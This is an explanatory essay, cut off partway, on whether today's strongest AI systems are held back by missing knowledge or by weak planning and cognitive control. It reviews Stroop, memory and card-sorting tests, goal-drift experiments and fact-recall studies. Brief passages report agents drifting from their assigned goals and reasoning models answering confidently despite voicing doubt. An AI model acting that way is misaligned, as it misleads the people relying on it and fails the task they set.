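# What limits the strongest AI systems: knowledge, communication, or planning and cognitive control

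## What the question asks and how a bottleneck can be found

Large language models are programs that produce text, code and actions on a computer after training on very large amounts of data. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones at a given date, already worked at the level of human experts in parts of mathematics and coding in 2025. They still fail at some work that skilled people can finish, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the models lack certain kinds of knowledge. Others think that information gets lost between a model and the people or programs it works with, that models plan badly or lose track of their goal while acting, or that they don't improve with experience. Still others doubt that any one ability explains the failures.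 The answer affects whether to spend money on more data, better channels of information, different training or a lasting memory.

The difficulty shows when someone who wants a car washed asks a model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres from home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces answers from two widely used models, Gemini and DeepSeek. Both recommend walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a controlled version at 100 metres, in which six of seven models preferred "walk" in all six phrasings of the question. Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, preferred "drive". Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards "drive", so the stated distance seems to have moved the models towards "walk".

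Wu and colleagues tested whether such models know the relevant fact. They wrote 1,145 tasks that hide an impossible premise among distracting figures, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and gave them to twelve models. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the impossibility and declining in 54.8% of cases. The researchers then went back to four other models and asked about the fact alone. Each answered correctly more than 90% of the time. A high rate was to be expected, because they re-asked only where the model had already noticed the obstacle and gone ahead anyway. The test does not show what the models knew where the obstacle never came up, which was 31.1% of all tasks for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers also selected the tasks for the failures they provoked, so 54.8% does not estimate performance in ordinary use. Still, the results show that a model can know a fact, and even state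 it, yet give an answer that ignores it.

### Terms

The car-wash question is put to a *model*, which takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions and reading their results, for instance by running a program and correcting it after an error message. The *harness* is the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and manages its context, which is the text the model has before it at each step. A *trace* records the agent's reasoning, actions and results during one run. When a run fails, the fault may lie in the harness. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to set out situation, task, action and result before answering the car-wash question. With this instruction alone, the model answered correctly in 100 of 100 trials. With the same instruction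 inside two longer prompts of the kind used in products, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials for one prompt and six of 20 for the other. Anyone who tested only the longer prompts would have blamed the model for an effect of the surrounding text.

*Stored knowledge* means the facts and skills that training leaves in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Supplied knowledge* reaches the model while it works, through its prompt, files or search results. *Recall* is producing a stored fact when a task needs it, and it can fail even when the fact is stored. *Communication* is exchanging the information a task needs, between a person and an agent or between agents. *Planning* is working out a sequence of future actions that would reach a goal, and *execution* is carrying out the steps of a known plan correctly. *Cognitive control* operates between planning and execution,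 and covers keeping to the goal, suppressing habitual responses, switching approach and resolving conflicts. *Learning* is acquiring knowledge or skill, in training or within a single run. *Continual learning* is the type of learning that produces lasting improvement from experience after deployment (the model's release for use).

The *knowing-doing gap* is the difference between what a model can correctly state and what it does when it acts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, for a model that can write down the right algorithm for a problem but cannot carry it out. The term describes a failure without explaining its cause. In the car-wash case, the model could have answered "walk" because it didn't recall the relevant fact (a failure of recall) or because a habitual link between short distances and walking overrode that fact (a failure of control).

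A *checkable task* is one whose result someone can verify quickly and objectively, often with a program. *Judgment* means choosing well when no such check exists. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

### Google DeepMind's map of abilities

These divisions have a long history in psychology, which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) draw on in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published by Google DeepMind that March. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for a system about as capable and as general as a person. Their framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem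 solving and social cognition, draw on those eight. For each faculty, the researchers propose to test a system on tasks it has not seen before, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and plot where the system falls in the human range.

Executive functions are the faculty most relevant to agents. Burnell and colleagues define them as higher-order abilities that make goal-directed behaviour possible by regulating thought and action, and they list six: setting and maintaining goals, planning, inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility, conflict resolution and working memory. Because this faculty includes both planning and the components of cognitive control, a low score for the whole faculty would not show whether a system had made a bad plan or abandoned a good one. Knowledge falls under memory, while communication is divided among perception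 (understanding language), generation (producing it) and social cognition (cooperating).

The framework also separates generating an output, which covers only execution, from deciding which output to generate, which belongs to reasoning and planning. Burnell and colleagues hold that the two can be at least partly independent. For example, the recommendation to walk is wrong even though it is fluent, grammatical and well argued.

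Burnell and colleagues caution against assuming that the lowest score in such a profile is the system's bottleneck. They see good theoretical grounds for expecting a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, but write that empirical work has yet to demonstrate how each faculty relates to real-world performance. Some human faculties may turn out not to matter for artificial systems at all. They also recommend testing the whole system, tools included, and concede that the intelligence one attributes to a model then depends on its harness. For example, a test of historical memory becomes a test of searching when the model has web search.

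### What counts as a bottleneck

A *bottleneck*, as the word is used here, is the ability whose improvement would raise performance on a stated set of tasks most, the others held fixed. The definition concerns marginal effects, the change in success for a small change in one ability. Suppose that every task in some set requires knowledge, communication and control, and that a model has what it needs on 95%, 90% and 50% of the tasks respectively. If success is the product of the three, then

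success = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.43.

Five more points of knowledge raise this to 0.45, and five more points of control raise it to 0.47, so control is the bottleneck. In general, the marginal effect of one factor is the product of the others, which here is 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 for knowledge and 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86 for control.

The arithmetic is correct, but the smallest factor in a product always has the largest marginal effect, so multiplying the abilities together assumes from the start that the weakest one is the bottleneck. Even then, the weakest ability matters most only if gains are measured in absolute points rather than proportionally. Raising any factor by a tenth of its value (control from 0.50 to 0.55, say, or communication from 0.90 to 0.99) raises success by a tenth.

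Multiplying also assumes that the abilities fail independently of one another. Keep the same three percentages and change only the overlap between failures:

| How the failures fall | Success now | Knowledge +5 points | Control +5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently (the product) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| All on the same tasks, as far as possible | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Always on different tasks | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

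In the second row, more knowledge alone would not help, because the model lacks control on every task where it lacks a fact. In the third row, better knowledge and better control would help equally, so neither is the bottleneck, although control is still far weaker than knowledge.

The product also excludes compensation. An agent with a search tool can look up a fact it does not know if it notices the gap and searches sensibly. Better control then brings better knowledge, so one cannot improve control with "the others held fixed".

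Measured scores can also depart from the product because doing two jobs at once is harder than doing each separately. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, studied mainly "System One" models, fast models that pick the next action from a supplied list without writing out any reasoning. In one experiment, each model received a record of past events, an ordered list of rules and the instruction to apply the first rule whose condition held. A commercial model named JEV read the relevant facts off the record almost perfectly, and it chose the right action every time when it received the facts alone. The product of those two scores is near-perfect, but JEV chose correctly in only 79.1% of cases when it received the full record. Overlap between failures cannot explain so large a loss, because JEV hardly ever failed at either job separately. GPT-6.1 Sol, the one model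 in the study that reasons before it answers, scored 92.8% from the full record, and most of its errors there were misreadings.

A bottleneck depends on both the model and the tasks. A closed-book exam on rare diseases requires a lot of stored knowledge and little control, so the 0.95 and the 0.50 might well be reversed. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol was the most accurate of their six strongest systems in every domain except customer service, where it came last of the six at 70.9%. This was largely because it sent the customer another message or looked up a record again when the reference solution made the change the customer had just confirmed.

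The time and money each improvement takes can reverse the ranking again. In the worked example, a point of control is worth 1.9 times as much as a point of knowledge. But if the point of knowledge takes an afternoon of adding documents and the point of control takes a new round of training, a sensible developer adds the documents first. What limits a system most can therefore differ from what one should improve next, and papers do not always distinguish the two.

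### Four ways to look for one

The most direct method is to supply what may be missing and measure how much performance improves. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) did this for the car-wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5, running 20 trials per condition. The model never answered the bare question correctly. Adding details about the user's car, location and parking raised its accuracy to 30%, while telling it to work through situation, task, action and result, which made it state the goal first, raised accuracy to 85%. Jo is an independent researcher and tested only one question, but Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 644 situations from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Supplying the facts a planner would need raised JEV's accuracy by 5.3 points, while supplying the next sub-goal, such as fetching a particular object, raised it by 16.3 points.

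An added ingredient rarely supplies only one thing. A sub-goal is both part of a plan and a piece of information, so its success does not show which of the two was lacking. Added text can also do harm. In situations where an agent had seen one needed object but not yet another, a correct list of facts that included the unvisited places led Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, to search when it should have fetched the object it knew about. Its accuracy in those situations fell from 65.9% to 34.1%. Supplied knowledge that produces no gain may therefore have helped and distracted the model equally.

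A second method assigns a cause to each failed run, but the assignment needs more justification than it usually gets. Li and colleagues asked each model factual questions about a situation alongside the choice of action. By their criterion, a wrong action after correct answers can count as a failure of deciding only if at least one action is right in every situation that shares those answers. Otherwise, the answers did not determine the choice, and the model may have lacked a fact that nobody asked about. The labels that mark actions as right or wrong can also be mistaken. By the study's own labels, 85% of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors followed a correct reading of the facts. When the researchers computed the consequences of those actions in three simulated environments, 34%, 64% and 96% of the supposed errors turned out to be as good as the labelled solution.

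Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, divide a model's decision into a belief about the current state, a preference among outcomes and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. They estimate the belief and the preference from the model's internal activity and its past choices. They tested a small model, gpt-oss-20b, in a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. However, the inferred preferences predicted only 45.2% of the model's choices in new situations, compared with about 25% for guessing among four moves, so it is still hard to tell a bad preference from a bad decision.

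Even a perfect classification of errors would show only how often each type occurs, not how much fixing it would improve performance. An agent that gets past its first mistake may make another one later and still fail, so removing the most frequent cause of failure can change little.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing abilities in isolation, which avoids the need to interpret failed runs. This approach assumes that a test of attention measures attention and little else. Psychologists call this construct validity, and the researchers list it among the main sources of uncertainty. JEV's results also show that a system can score well on separate abilities but perform poorly when it has to combine them. Averaging the scores does not help, because a high score on one ability can hide a low score on another.

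The remaining method is to compare scores across many models and see which ability correlates with success as an agent. But models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most others, so correlations between benchmarks do little to distinguish the abilities. Wu and colleagues found that avoiding their traps correlated closely with general reasoning ability, which is equally consistent with control being decisive and with it being a by-product of something broader. The number of models can also overstate the amount of evidence. Five of the fourteen System One models in Li and colleagues' comparison derive from the same base model, Qwen3.8-27B, so they are hardly five independent observations.

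### What experts named in 2025

One can also ask people who work on these systems. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues did this for AISI in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, combining interviews inside and outside the institute with a literature review and a workshop. They identified eight limitations that kept AI systems, as of September 2025, from automating most cognitive labour. AISI's public summary, published on 23 October 2025, has six headings: tasks that are hard to verify, tasks that take people a long time, complex environments, reliability, adaptability and original insight.

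The headings do not include a shortage of facts. AISI lists fabricated statements under reliability and notes that they may come from training that rewards confident claims, in which case they are weak evidence of how much a model knows. Adaptability is the heading closest to a lack of knowledge, since it includes learning the context of a particular job, which general training does not supply. Some of the experts thought AGI was impossible without continual learning.

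The choice of experts limits what this list can show. Most of the people AISI interviewed believe that continued scaling, meaning more computing power and data for the existing kind of model, will be enough to reach AGI, and AISI warns that the result does not represent the full range of opinion. People who think a new paradigm is necessary might have produced a different list. Three of the six headings also name kinds of task without identifying the abilities those tasks require. People who think the bottleneck is planning, memory or reliable execution could all cite agents' poor performance on long tasks in 2025 as support.

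## The view that planning and cognitive control are the limit

People who think that planning and cognitive control limit the strongest systems start from agents' trouble with long tasks. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Models already hold most of the knowledge that such tasks require.
2. A long task also requires an agent to keep its goal, resist distractions and notice its errors, since an unnoticed mistake can spoil the steps after it.
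3. Models do these things worse than people who know as much.
4. Improving them would therefore raise performance more than improving anything else.

*Beyond Scaling* (2026) concludes that "the marginal lever for agentic capability has migrated" from knowledge of the world to executive control. The paper compares today's largest models to patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Such patients keep their fluent language and general knowledge but fail to plan several steps ahead or carry out a goal. The comparison illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it, because abilities that a brain injury can separate need not be separable in software. The paper also claims that more training on text cannot produce executive control, so developers must build it as a separate layer. The argument above doesn't need this stronger claim, since control could be the bottleneck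 and still improve with ordinary training.

The LessWrong essay *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* suggests that metacognition, the set of skills for managing one's own thinking, is a major part of what separates models from competent people. Examples are pausing to ask what to think about next and double-checking a step before answering. The essay says models might lack these skills because hardly any training text records how its writer decided when to stop, go back or check. Grammar is visible in every sentence, and reasoning falls somewhere in between.

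The essay's main evidence is a November 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, who compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent more of their time than the models did thinking about how to proceed. As problems became less structured, the models narrowed their range of strategies when they should have widened it, and they often repeated checks they had already made. According to the essay, newer models should do somewhat better than the open-weight ones in that study. Step 3 also requires people and models to have equal knowledge, and giving them the same problems doesn't ensure that.

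### The Stroop test

Psychological tests of control avoid this difficulty because they require almost no knowledge. In the Stroop test, a person sees the word RED in blue ink and has to say "blue". Reading is so automatic that the word interferes with naming the colour. *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) reports giving the test to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024 that accept images. Each image held between one and forty items, and the models had to either read the words or name the colours (Dolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*). In some lists every word matched its ink, in some none did, and others mixed the two. Control lists contained neutral words or strings of the letter X.

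TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that when no word matched its ink, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% with ten, 22% with twenty and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 76% correctly with twenty words but only 24% with forty. People stay at about 95% even in tests that last up to an hour. The journal's press release on EurekAlert!, *AI fails classic attention test*, reports that in mixed lists accuracy on the mismatched words fell to nearly zero. Dolan gives lower figures for long lists than the other two accounts (1% for GPT-4o at both twenty and forty words, 10% for Claude at forty), which may come from the mixed lists.

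The models failed only when a readable word appeared in a conflicting colour. They named the colours of the X strings correctly, as the German technology site heise reports in *Stroop effect*, and read the words almost perfectly. It is therefore unlikely that they saw the colours badly or lost their place in a long list. The press release shows a conversation from January 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a ten-word list without instructions. It identified the Stroop test and set out which word went with which colour, but got three of the ten wrong.

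The control lists don't show where in the model the conflict arises. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the test with a coloured word in each image, so there was no long list during which a model could lose the goal. Small models were still worse at naming the colour when the word didn't match it. The question, "What color is the word in this image?", was deliberately ambiguous, since it could also mean the colour that the word names. Rewording the question changed the size of the interference but did not remove it, while scale and training to follow instructions reduced it. In models, the Stroop test may therefore partly measure competition between two features of an image, which is closer to perception than to keeping a goal.

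Patel and colleagues argue more broadly that transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, lack a mechanism for executive control and fail to increase control as interference rises. Their abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints in *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes transformers as "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long contexts. However, one result looks more human than this suggests, because the models did better on a list of mismatched words than on a mixed one. People should too, since they do better on a mismatched word when the word before it was also mismatched, although their performance doesn't collapse on either list. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes this effect of the previous word as a signature of cognitive control.

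The evidence on later models is a weak basis for a claim about every transformer. In September 2025 the researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller sample. TechRadar quotes the paper as finding "slight" improvements over the older models, and the press release describes the results as similar. "Slight" doesn't specify how many words each model could handle, and all three models were more than a year old by October 2026.

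Patel told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists. He would regard this as a task-specific habit learned through exposure, not as general control. If so, a better Stroop score could never count against his view. A fairer test would use a conflict that the model had not seen in training, where neither the habit nor the remedy was specific to naming colours.

GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can also pass the test more easily, by writing and running a program that names the colours without error. Patel compares this to people blurring their vision so that they can't read the words, which would invalidate the test. He is right if the aim is to find out whether the model can suppress reading. But a bottleneck is a limit on what the whole system can do, and a system that reliably writes the program has no problem with ink colours. That reliability is in doubt,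 because Patel says that some of the models were inconsistent about when they turned to code. Choosing the right method every time is itself a matter of control, so a model that can write the program may still fail because of poor control.

### Strong memory and weak control

When a model loses its goal, the cause might be poor memory rather than poor control. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in six open-weight models from 2024, two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. They wrote thirty variants of their prompts to reduce the influence of wording.

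The memory tests included repeating digits and the operation span, in which one checks a series of sums while remembering a number shown after each. The test of attention was the flanker task, in which one responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores its neighbours. The test of flexibility was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule changes occasionally without warning, and the player has to find the new one.

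| Test | Proportion correct, six models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 50 digits | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Operation span | 0.92–0.99 | 0.53 |
| Reading span (judging sentences while remembering words) | 0.66–0.98 | 0.48 |
| Comparing a letter with the one three places back | 0.67–0.85 | 0.75 |
| Flanker task, conflicting neighbours | about 0.40–0.60 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Card sorting, instructions written for people | 0.12–0.32 | 0.77 |

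The high memory scores are partly due to the test format, because a model can copy the digits from its context, while a person has to remember them after they disappear. Accuracy at reversing fifteen digits ranged from zero to 0.83, though few people could do that at all.

De Langis and colleagues found no human-like correlation between memory and the other two abilities, and they conclude that working memory is not the bottleneck. Six models are too few to establish this. Nearly all of them stored digits almost perfectly, and most did about as well at card sorting as a player who picked one of the three rules at random for each card. With so little variation in either score, a correlation would be hard to detect. The results show that a model can have everything it needs in its context and still fail to use it.

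Several features of the flanker task could mislead a language model. Tokenisation, the splitting of text into the chunks that a model processes, can't explain the errors, because the researchers verified that no chunk contained two of the letters. But the models may have had difficulty with the idea of a centre, as the researchers concede in an earlier version of the study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). In the later version, one reasoning model's output included the question of whether "middle" might mean the third letter. A model that picks the wrong letter because it miscounted hasn't failed to suppress a distraction.

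Reasoning recovered most of the accuracy lost on this task. Llama-3.1-8B answered 47.1% of the conflicting strings correctly, and a version trained to reason before it answers reached 91.0%. A larger Qwen model rose from 63.8% to 98.5% with reasoning. Both reasoning models often wrote thousands of tokens to solve a problem that takes a person less than half a second. This takes a lot of computation, but an agent with time to think would not be limited by this kind of distraction.

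Card sorting improved much less. With the instructions written for people, the reasoning version of Llama scored 0.14, against 0.31 for the ordinary one. Qwen3-8B, which reasons, did better than the older Qwen2-7B (0.47 against 0.30), but the two belong to different generations, so reasoning may not be the cause. Telling the model to keep its rule after "correct" and change it after "incorrect" also had mixed effects. This written strategy raised Llama-3.1-70B from 0.31 to 0.50 and Qwen2-72B from 0.32 to 0.48, while Llama-3.1-8B fell slightly. Putting the same advice under clear headings raised Qwen2-72B's score slightly further but cut Gemma-2-27B's from 0.41 to 0.20. A written strategy can evidently make up for some of the deficit in some models, but none of these versions reached the human level.

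The card-sorting failures are less clearly failures of flexibility. An inflexible player keeps using the old rule after it has changed. In the 2026 version, the models did this on only 2% to 9% of cards, compared with 12% for healthy adults. Most of their errors followed no previous rule, which suggests that they hadn't worked out a rule at all. But in the 2025 version, the same six models applied the old rule on 31% to 50% of cards in a test of the same design. The results therefore conflict on whether the models failed to suppress an old rule or to infer a new one, which are different abilities. The title of a 2025 paper by Hao, Alexandre and Yu, cited in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), claims human-level flexibility for visual models on the same test.

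### Whether control is one ability in models

A larger comparison suggests that the deficit varies widely between tests. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published human data. Its Stroop test replaced the ink colour with a written label, so poor vision could not cause errors. The models' average accuracy fell from 92.6% when the label and word agreed to 55.5% when they conflicted, while human accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. When the two conflicted, the models answered with the word instead of the label 37.6% of the time.

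On two other tests of control, the same models were much closer to people. In a flanker task with arrows, conflicting neighbours raised the models' error rate by 12.5 percentage points and people's by 5.9. In a go/no-go task, where one must respond to one colour and not to others, models responded wrongly 25.4% of the time and people 21.4%. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance variation among model families. The models ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters, and the larger ones were not consistently closer to people across the full set of tests.

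Hou and colleagues then tested whether labels such as "cognitive control" help to predict a model's scores. For each held-out model family, they predicted the score on one task from the family's general level on the others, then added its scores on tasks with the same label as a predictor. Grouping tasks by label gave no reliable advantage over grouping them at random. A poor Stroop score is therefore little help in predicting how well a model will hold back a response in another setting, let alone whether it will keep to a goal during a day's work on a computer.

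*A Cognitive Battery for Foundation Models*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses a different weakness of such tests, which can miss failures that appear only at higher difficulty. Its five benchmarks cover attention, learning, metacognition, executive control and social reasoning, with 25,390 items in all. Each raises one source of difficulty step by step, such as the number of distractors or rules, to measure how performance declines. The Stroop results show why this is useful, since a test that stopped at five words would have found little wrong with GPT-4o. The paper leaves model scores to a later release, so it doesn't yet support either side.

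### Keeping a goal and looking ahead

Tests on agents more closely resemble the work the argument is about. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents instructed to minimise emissions during a first phase and maximise profit after that. Unlike GPT-4o-mini, newer models consistently identified the new goal when the first phase ended. Most of them still drifted from the current goal in both phases. Not knowing the goal cannot explain this failure, so it is better evidence for a control deficit than any of the laboratory tests.

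In a harder test that reversed the agents' goal, GPT and Gemini models kept to the new goal much better than the standard Qwen and Claude models. All four families use transformers, so differences in training seem to matter a great deal. This counts against the idea that the transformer architecture rules out executive control.

Planning depends on predicting what will happen, and *World Agent* (2026) tests this on models current in September 2026. The models had to keep a simulated world running. On the part of the test that nine of them shared, they completed 69% to 81% of what the task required. Their scores for looking ahead were far lower. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 0.225, and every other model scored below 0.2. None could reliably predict the state of the world 48 time units ahead.

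The models that were best at looking ahead were not the best overall, so these scores support the view that planning is the limit less than they seem to. If poor prediction held the models back on these tasks, we would expect better predictors to tend to do better. The study concludes that keeping a world running is not a single skill. Perhaps an agent that checks the world often enough can react to changes and has less need to foresee them.

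*CheeseBench* (2026) shows the clearest sign of improvement over time. It adapts rodent behaviour experiments, including tests of working memory, for AI models. GPT-4.1, from early 2025, succeeded in 55.6% of trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 70.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 86.7%, closing the gap with the rodents. The frontier models had only ten trials per task in each of three presentation formats, so small differences between their scores mean little.

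The "ShuttleBox" task was an exception. An older open-weight model reached 95% on it, but most frontier models scored between 10% and 40%. The researchers suggest that the newer models were more cautious about acting while rewards were noisy, and so learned too slowly for a test that ended after 50 steps. Such caution would be an advantage in many jobs, so a low score on a test of control can come from a sensible policy that doesn't suit the test.

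### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Losing track of a goal might show in how consistently a model fails. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is the tendency to give different answers on different attempts. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

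Suppose that two models each answer a multiple-choice question correctly 40% of the time. There are four options. Model A picks the same wrong option in the other 60% of attempts, while model B spreads its mistakes evenly over all three wrong options. If one writes each answer as a row of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and measures error by squared distance from the correct row, both models have an average error of 1.2. The split differs:

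| | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The difference matters when one asks each model the same question many times and takes the most common answer, because model B will then be right and model A will be wrong.

The paper is named after Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that more intelligent entities behave less coherently and fit a single goal less well. It examines how the split changes as models become more capable and tasks more complex. In a synthetic environment built to check its findings, variance came to dominate the error as models grew larger. If the same holds for agents at work, their remaining failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong objective. Better control would then become more valuable as models improve.

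However, variance measures control only indirectly. A model that guesses because it lacks a fact will also give different answers each time, so a gap in knowledge can produce high variance. Conversely, a model that reads out the word on every Stroop trial has failed to suppress a habit, but because it fails consistently, all of its error is bias. A developer can use the split between bias and variance to judge whether repeated attempts are worthwhile, but identifying the missing ability takes a further experiment.

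### From a deficit to a bottleneck

Only an intervention can test the last step of the argument, so even a large deficit in control would not establish it. Li and colleagues ran one such test in ALFWorld, and found that giving a fast model the next sub-goal helped it about three times as much as giving it the relevant facts. However, a sub-goal supplies information as well as part of a plan.

The LessWrong essay reports that Kargupta and colleagues tried to improve models' management of their thinking directly, by prompting them to use the type of thinking that had helped most on a given problem. This raised performance substantially for some models and problems, but lowered it almost as often. It tended to hurt weaker models' performance more. The researchers did not try the method on DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in their study, so it is unclear whether a frontier model would benefit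 more or less.

Training doesn't automatically supply the missing skills either. The essay cites AbstentionBench, a test that includes unanswerable and underspecified questions. Models trained to reason were often worse than ordinary models at declining to answer or asking for clarification. Some expressed doubt while reasoning but then answered confidently. The essay also cites Double-Checker, a study which found that reasoning models tended to repeat their errors when reviewing their own work, but that a modest amount of training in criticism greatly improved their performance on difficult mathematics.

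The most relevant result for a strong model comes from Socratic Self-Refine, a method that makes the model break its solution into questions and answers and check each step. According to the essay, this improved GPT-5's results on hard mathematics problems over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so the gain can't come from new stored knowledge. It also beat a simpler form of self-revision, which suggests that how the model checked its work mattered, not only how long it spent. Mathematics has verifiable answers, though, and a model may find it much harder to notice its mistakes in work where a correct step has no exact definition.

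## The view that knowledge is the limit

People who think that knowledge is the limit deny that models already hold most of the knowledge their tasks require, an assumption behind the argument for control. Some believe that the facts are missing from the model's weights, which would call for more data or a larger model. Others believe that the weights contain the facts but that the model can't produce them when a task needs them, which would call for different training or more time to think. Still others have a particular job in mind, where much of what a good employee knows concerns one company's systems, customers and habits, and never appeared in any training text. Someone has to supply that knowledge, or the agent has to pick it up at work.

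The simplest argument for this view is that models lack some facts. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact it never learned, such as a stranger's date of birth, however well it plans, and frontier models still get many short factual questions wrong. In an April 2026 table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the best score on SimpleQA Verified, a test of such questions, was 77.3%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. However, a wrong answer doesn't show that the fact was missing, because the model may have stored it but failed to recall it.

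### Empty shelves and lost keys

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a way to tell the two apart using only a model's answers. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. Each fact links two things in the order the article names them, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk, the club where it played its first gig.

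The researchers test whether a model has *encoded* a fact, meaning stored it in its weights, by showing it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question added to the same text. This resembles training, so it gives the model the best chance of producing what it stored. They test whether the model *knows* the fact by asking four questions without the article. These are a direct question (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and a reversed one (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?), each in two wordings.

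The model answers every question eight times, and its grade is

grade = correct answers / (correct + incorrect answers).

It passes if the grade is above 0.5, so five correct answers out of eight are enough and four are not. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tasks with the article's text, and as known if it passes all four questions without it. The researchers test knowledge both with and without "thinking", which means letting the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. They never allow thinking in the test of encoding, because the model might then derive the fact from others. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

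| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Calderon and colleagues profiled 13 models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and four sizes of the open-weight Gemma 3. Frontier models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking, and still failed to recall 11–12% with thinking. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and a larger share of stronger models' errors.

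The definitions account for part of this gap, because a model needs only one success to show that it encoded a fact but four to show that it knows it. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each question would appear to have encoded 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of the facts but to know only 0.95⁴ = 81% of them, even though every question was equally hard. But some gap remains under an easier standard. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 without thinking recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

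The choice of facts matters more for the claim that models lack knowledge. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because models had probably read it, and they warn that the findings may not apply to other sources. Their results are therefore consistent with the view that models lack the details of a rare disease or an old industrial machine.

### Why rare facts and reversed questions are harder

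Earlier researchers noticed that models do badly on obscure facts and usually concluded that the models lacked room to store them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a much wider gap. The researchers explain that recall depends on how closely a question resembles the text from which the model learned the fact. A popular fact presumably occurs in many texts and wordings, so a question is more likely to resemble one of them.

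The order of the two names matters for a similar reason. In 2024, Berglund and colleagues documented the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not produce A when given B. Language models learn by predicting the next word from the words before it, so a sentence that starts with Oasis and ends with the Boardwalk trains a model to go from the band to the club but gives it no practice in the other direction. Later researchers also attributed the problem to the course of training or an imbalance in the data, and most of the remedies they proposed changed the training or the architecture.

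The reversal curse had weakened by 2026 but persisted. Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer facts from reversed questions than from direct ones. GPT-5 recalled 74% from reversed questions and 82.9% from direct ones. When the models could choose from four answers, nine did better on the reversed questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models connect the two names in both directions but fail to recall the connection.

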